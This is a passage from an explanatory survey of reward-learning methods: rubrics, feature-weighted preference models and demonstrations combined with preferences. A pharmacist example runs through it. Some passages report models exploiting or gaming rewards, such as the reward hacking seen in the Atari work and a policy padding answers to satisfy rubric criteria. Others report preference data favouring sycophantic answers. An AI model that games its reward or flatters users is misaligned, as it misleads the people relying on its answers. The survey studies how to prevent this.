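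Google DeepMind's interpretability team came closer to a replication. It adapted both of Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash, starting with a short list of positive traits. A stronger Gemini model wrote conversations that demonstrated the traits, mostly by giving advice on difficult situations. The team tested the resulting model in four unfamiliar settings, including the email-agent scenario and long conversations in which a simulated therapy client pressed the model to confirm delusions.

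The demonstrations improved behavior in all four settings, though sometimes only slightly. Documents helped in most of them, and often added to the effect of the demonstrations. But the team spent many weeks on the documents before they helped, and early attempts often damaged the model's other abilities. Some models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The documents that worked explained how to balance the traits against one another and when not to act on them. The team suspected this guidance mattered but didn't test it separately.

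The team also saw a model misgeneralize from demonstrations. To teach it to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, the team wrote many examples of it doing so. The model began asking for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the dataset contained too few cases where asking was wrong. The pharmacist's lesson about "my heart pills" could have the same effect unless it also includes patients who name their medicines.

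Finally, the team compared demonstrations with preference pairs built from the same kind of prompts. The preferred answer showed the trait, and the rejected one came from a model without the trait in its instructions. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely rather than making the preferred ones more likely, so the team switched to a variant that limits this effect. The pairs sometimes gave marginally better results than the demonstrations, but not consistently, and training was harder to keep stable, so the team concluded that they weren't worth the trouble. But language models wrote both answers in every pair, so the comparison didn't test what an expert's own judgments would have added.

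## Methods that combine decomposition with preferences

The pharmacist can both name criteria and compare answers. The named criteria identify which features the learner should look at, and the comparisons can show how much each feature counts or reveal a criterion that nobody wrote down.

### Saying why

Suppose a pharmacist compares two answers about ibuprofen and says, "This one, because it mentions bleeding." If the chosen answer was also longer, the choice alone could be explained by a preference for long answers. The stated reason makes that explanation unlikely, because the pharmacist would probably have mentioned length if it had mattered.

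*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turned this inference into training data. Its system asks which option the person prefers, which is better on each feature, and which features mattered. It then swaps the two options' values on the features the person didn't name and keeps the same winner. The pharmacist's choice would yield a second pair in which a short answer that mentions bleeding beats a long one that doesn't.

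If mentioning bleeding is worth a and extra length is worth b, the original choice is only evidence that a + b is positive. The new pair, with the lengths swapped, is evidence that a − b is positive too. For any given a, the Bradley-Terry loss on the two pairs is lowest when b = 0, so the learner gives length no weight. When two options differ in five unmentioned features, swapping every combination of them produces 31 extra pairs.

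Peng and colleagues tested the method on imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as color and smell. With simulated answers, it learned a more accurate reward from fewer pairs than ordinary comparisons did, especially when only one feature mattered. It also outperformed ordinary comparisons on the flight-booking task from Lin and colleagues' study, where GPT-4 read people's written descriptions and listed the features that mattered to them.

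In a study with 36 people, those who compared mushrooms and also described what mattered didn't take significantly longer than those who only compared them. But each group had only 12 people, so the study could have missed a real difference. As in Ghosal and colleagues' study, the participants worked from a reward function they were given.

The method assumes that features the expert doesn't mention are irrelevant, which is risky if the expert forgets something. Suppose the answer that mentions bleeding gives a safe dose of paracetamol and the other gives a dangerous one. If the pharmacist mentions only bleeding, the system will create a pair in which the preferred answer gives the dangerous dose. The experiments also used the same features in training and testing, so they don't show what happens when a new feature matters, such as the form of a medicine. Peng and colleagues add that swapping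 features can be difficult in text.

### Naming the features and fitting the weights

Experts can instead name the features once and let comparisons set the weights. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, chose 13 features, including factuality, readability and enough detail. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 on every feature. The reward is

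r(x, y) = Σ λⱼ fⱼ(x, y)

where fⱼ is the standardized score for feature j and λⱼ is its weight. Including the answer's length, comparisons had to determine only 14 weights, whereas an ordinary reward model adjusts a whole neural network.

Reward models with named features needed much less data than ordinary reward models to give consistent results. The researchers trained pairs of models on separate sets of comparisons and checked whether the two models in each pair scored answers alike. The models with named features agreed consistently once each had more than about 500 comparisons. Ordinary reward models agreed poorly, especially with little data.

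The named features also made the reward harder to exploit. The researchers used an existing reward model in place of human judges and trained reward models with and without named features on its choices, using the same 3-billion-parameter language model for both kinds. They then used each to pick the best of up to 256 answers. As the number of answers grew, the existing model's scores closely followed those of the model with named features, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on both datasets. They followed the ordinary model's scores less closely, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.06.

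It's less clear how much of the benefit came from having several features. On one dataset, Claude 2 judged the selected answers better than randomly chosen ones 74% of the time when they were selected using all the features, 71% using only the language model's helpfulness score, and 59% using the ordinary reward model. Much of the gain may therefore have come simply from asking a language model for a score.

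The fitted weights can also be hard to interpret when features overlap. One model gave relevance and readability small negative weights, although people presumably don't prefer irrelevant answers. Heavy selection produced unusual answers in the tests, but the prompts were new ones from the same datasets and weren't deliberately unlike those in training.

A language model may be able to choose the features too. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) automatically found features that performed about as well as Go and colleagues' hand-picked ones, and larger automatic sets did better. But those features were general, and the pharmacist might still know of one that isn't apparent from a dataset, like the extra input in Tien and colleagues' itch-scratching task.

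Separate weights also let an expert overrule the preference data. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained a separate preference model for each of 12 principles and fitted their weights to human choices. Only the principle of avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) received a negative weight, because people had tended to choose the more sycophantic answers. A developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new comparisons. This change slightly reduced accuracy on the original choices, as expected if people had favored flattery. Lamparth and colleagues' results suggest also checking whether the trained policy has picked up another bias instead.

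### Turning choices into criteria

Preferences can also help when the expert hasn't written any criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a method for judging images. Given a person's choice between two images, a model writes several rubrics that might explain it. The system then checks whether a judge using each rubric picks the same image, and revises or discards the rubrics that fail. It merges the rest into one rubric for the task. Judges agreed with people 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points more often with these rubrics than without them.

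Reward confusion can still produce a rubric that passes this check, such as one that requires the phrase "ask your doctor". But the pharmacist can read and delete that criterion, which would be much harder if it were encoded in a neural network's weights.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, made it harder for the rubric to simply describe the preferred response by giving the rubric writer only the prompt. They trained the writer and the judge in turn, rewarding each when the judge picked the response the human chose. This improved accuracy by an average of 4.7% across nine tests of judging, but reward confusion is still possible.

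### When a model's own rubric misleads it

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) found that rubrics can make a judge less accurate. When a judge based on Tulu3-8B used rubrics written by its own base model, its average accuracy on four tests fell from 55.0% to 52.8%. A judge based on Qwen3-8B improved slightly, from 74.7% to 75.6%.

Rubrics had large effects in both directions that the averages don't show. On 300 difficult pairs, the Qwen judge was right 61% of the time without a rubric, 75% with good rubrics and 49% with bad ones. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they separated the chosen answer from the rejected one, so some difference was to be expected. But the bad rubrics evidently turned many correct judgments into wrong ones.

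C2 uses preferences to tell helpful rubrics from misleading ones. For each pair of answers, it samples 16 rubrics and measures how each changes the judge's confidence. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a 60% chance without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still picks the right answer. The system trains a rubric writer to produce helpful rubrics and trains the judge to decide whether to rely on them. If the judge rejects a rubric, it compares the answers without one.

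This raised average accuracy to 58.3% for Tulu and 78.5% for Qwen. The Qwen result matched that of an ordinary judge using rubrics from a model four times as large, but the Tulu result fell short of the 70.4% it would have reached with the larger model's rubrics. When 90% of the rubrics it received were bad, the trained Qwen judge was still right 70% of the time, compared with 52% for a judge that couldn't reject them.

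The four tests came from different datasets than the training pairs, which is some evidence of generalization. But the method labels a rubric helpful whenever it leads to the recorded choice, so it can't detect a criterion that leads to that choice only by coincidence. The training also used an existing preference dataset, so the results don't show how well a judge would learn to reject bad rubrics from an expert's own choices.

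### Improving an expert's guidelines

The pharmacist could write general guidelines for judging answers instead of a rubric for every question. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with such guidelines, written by experts. For each pair of answers, a language model lists the important differences, writes criteria for them based on the guidelines, and scores the first answer against the second from −2 to 2 on each criterion. The overall score is the weighted average of these scores.

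Suppose the first answer explains bleeding much better than the second (+2, weight 5), is slightly worse on when to ask the prescriber (−1, weight 3), and has the same tone (0, weight 1). Its score is (10 − 3 + 0)/9, or about 0.78, so it is the preferred answer.

The system then revised the experts' guidelines using about 2,000 human preferences. A model proposed adding, deleting or changing principles, and the system kept the versions that agreed most often with people's choices. The model was given only the overall accuracy, which made it harder to write principles that fit particular pairs. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 85.4% with the original guidelines to 90.7% with the revised ones. The preferences therefore helped correct what the experts had left out or worded badly.

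Experts can also revise the guidelines for a field after looking at groups of mistakes. These revisions raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3% on a varied set of Chinese-language preferences.

One comparison comes close to testing criteria against preferences alone. An 8-billion-parameter model using the guidelines averaged 82.6% on four tests, while a reward model of the same size and family, trained on 26 million preference pairs, averaged 77.6%. The model using the guidelines scored much higher on two tests and slightly lower on the other two. However, a much larger model had helped refine the guidelines, and the model using them could write out its comparison, while the reward model could only give a score.

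Jia and colleagues also trained a policy with each kind of reward. The guidelines raised the average on five public tests from 68.4 to 71.3, but most of the gain came from one test. The reward models may have differed in size as well as method. The researchers kept the 2,000 preferences separate from the judging tests, but didn't set up a situation the guidelines had failed to anticipate.

The amount of detail in an expert's guidance can matter a great deal. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent create tests for other agents. In one case, when a human described what to test in a single sentence, the model behind the agent scored 84.4 on the resulting test. With detailed instructions and selected sources, the agent made a much harder test, on which the same model scored 43.5. The sources may explain part of the difference. In separate work, the researchers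 used rubrics aligned with human experts as rewards to improve a model's writing.

### When part of the score falls

A rubric score can rise while something the rubric measures gets worse. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on model-written rubrics for chat, science and medicine. They sorted the chat criteria into five groups: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety.

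The total score kept rising, but the score for communication style stalled. When the researchers statistically removed what each group shared with the others, both style and factual reliability declined. Scores for conciseness fell steadily as the model added irrelevant or repeated material to meet other criteria. The rubrics here included criteria for such faults but gave them too little weight, whereas those in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had barely covered them.

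Xia and colleagues therefore compare answers within each group of criteria. They apply GRPO's normalization to each group separately, then average the results. Suppose the pharmacist's rubric has 12 points for content and 3 for clarity.

| Answer | Content | Clarity | Ordinary total | Average after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/12 | 3/3 | 13/15 | +0.84 |
| B | 12/12 | 2/3 | 14/15 | +0.18 |
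| C | 6/12 | 2/3 | 8/15 | −1.02 |

The ordinary total favors B, but balancing favors A, the only answer with full marks for clarity. Balancing keeps the model from losing clarity to gain a few more content points. It also discards the pharmacist's decision to give content four times as much weight, which could be dangerous if B earned its extra points for mentioning bleeding.

Balancing improved late-training results in every subject. On the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond, average accuracy rose from 40.7% to 49.7%, compared with 45.0% for the better version of rubric dropout. The gain in medicine was smaller, from 53.8% to 55.7%, about the same as with dropout, probably because those rubrics were already more balanced. The total rubric score rose about as fast as before, so the method wasn't simply slowing training down.

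### Recovering what the rubric left out

Balancing can't help with a quality that no criterion mentions. To capture such qualities, Xia and colleagues added the score of a reward model trained on ordinary preferences. They used the rubric scores to predict this score, then kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores, divided by its usual size.

Suppose two answers meet the same rubric criteria, but the reward model scores one higher because the other would frighten a patient into stopping warfarin. That difference stays in the reward because the rubric can't account for it. The method removes the part of the preference score that the rubric does account for, to avoid rewarding the same quality twice.

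The table shows average results late in training on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult chat requests.

| Training signal | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61.8% |
| Rubric | 67.4% |
| Rubric with balanced groups | 72.5% |
| Preference reward alone | 77.1% |
| Rubric and preference rewards added together | 78.1% |
| Balanced rubric plus the unexplained part of the preference reward | 79.6% |

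The preference reward alone did far better than the rubric, and combining the two added only 2.5 points. This is one of the few experiments that trains the same policy on both kinds of reward, but it doesn't compare them at equal human effort. Language models wrote the rubrics, and the reward model was trained on an existing preference dataset. The win rate may also favor that reward model, because it measures which answer a judge prefers overall, and the model was trained on such choices.

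The reward model's biases may also be part of what the rubric can't explain. If the model favors confident answers, as those in Fein and colleagues' tests did, and no criterion covers confidence, the method will preserve that bias. Xia and colleagues tested this part of their method only on chat because suitable reward models for science and medicine weren't readily available. They used separate benchmarks, but none left out a particular kind of situation to see whether preferences would recover the missing criterion.

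### Demonstrations first, preferences second

Researchers were combining expert demonstrations with preferences before language models made rubrics practical. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained an agent to imitate an expert's play, then improved it with comparisons of short clips. They estimated that comparisons supply only a few hundred bits per hour. This fits the earlier calculation, since 900 comparisons an hour at 0.33 bits each would supply about 300 bits.

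Demonstrations also brought the agent to parts of a game it wouldn't have found by exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained only on preferences made no progress. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons beat one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. A program supplied most of the comparisons, using the game's true score.

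Preferences could in turn make up for the demonstrator's limits. The combined method beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games, and agents exceeded human performance in two. But demonstrations made the agent worse in Enduro, which the expert played relatively poorly. In Private Eye, adding preferences seriously damaged what the agent had learned by imitation, unless the researchers also used the demonstrations as examples of preferred behavior.

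Ibarz and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same games and encountered reward hacking, but their results still suggest a use for the pharmacist's demonstrations. A few written answers about thrush gel could teach the model to attempt such questions, so that the pharmacist has answers worth comparing.
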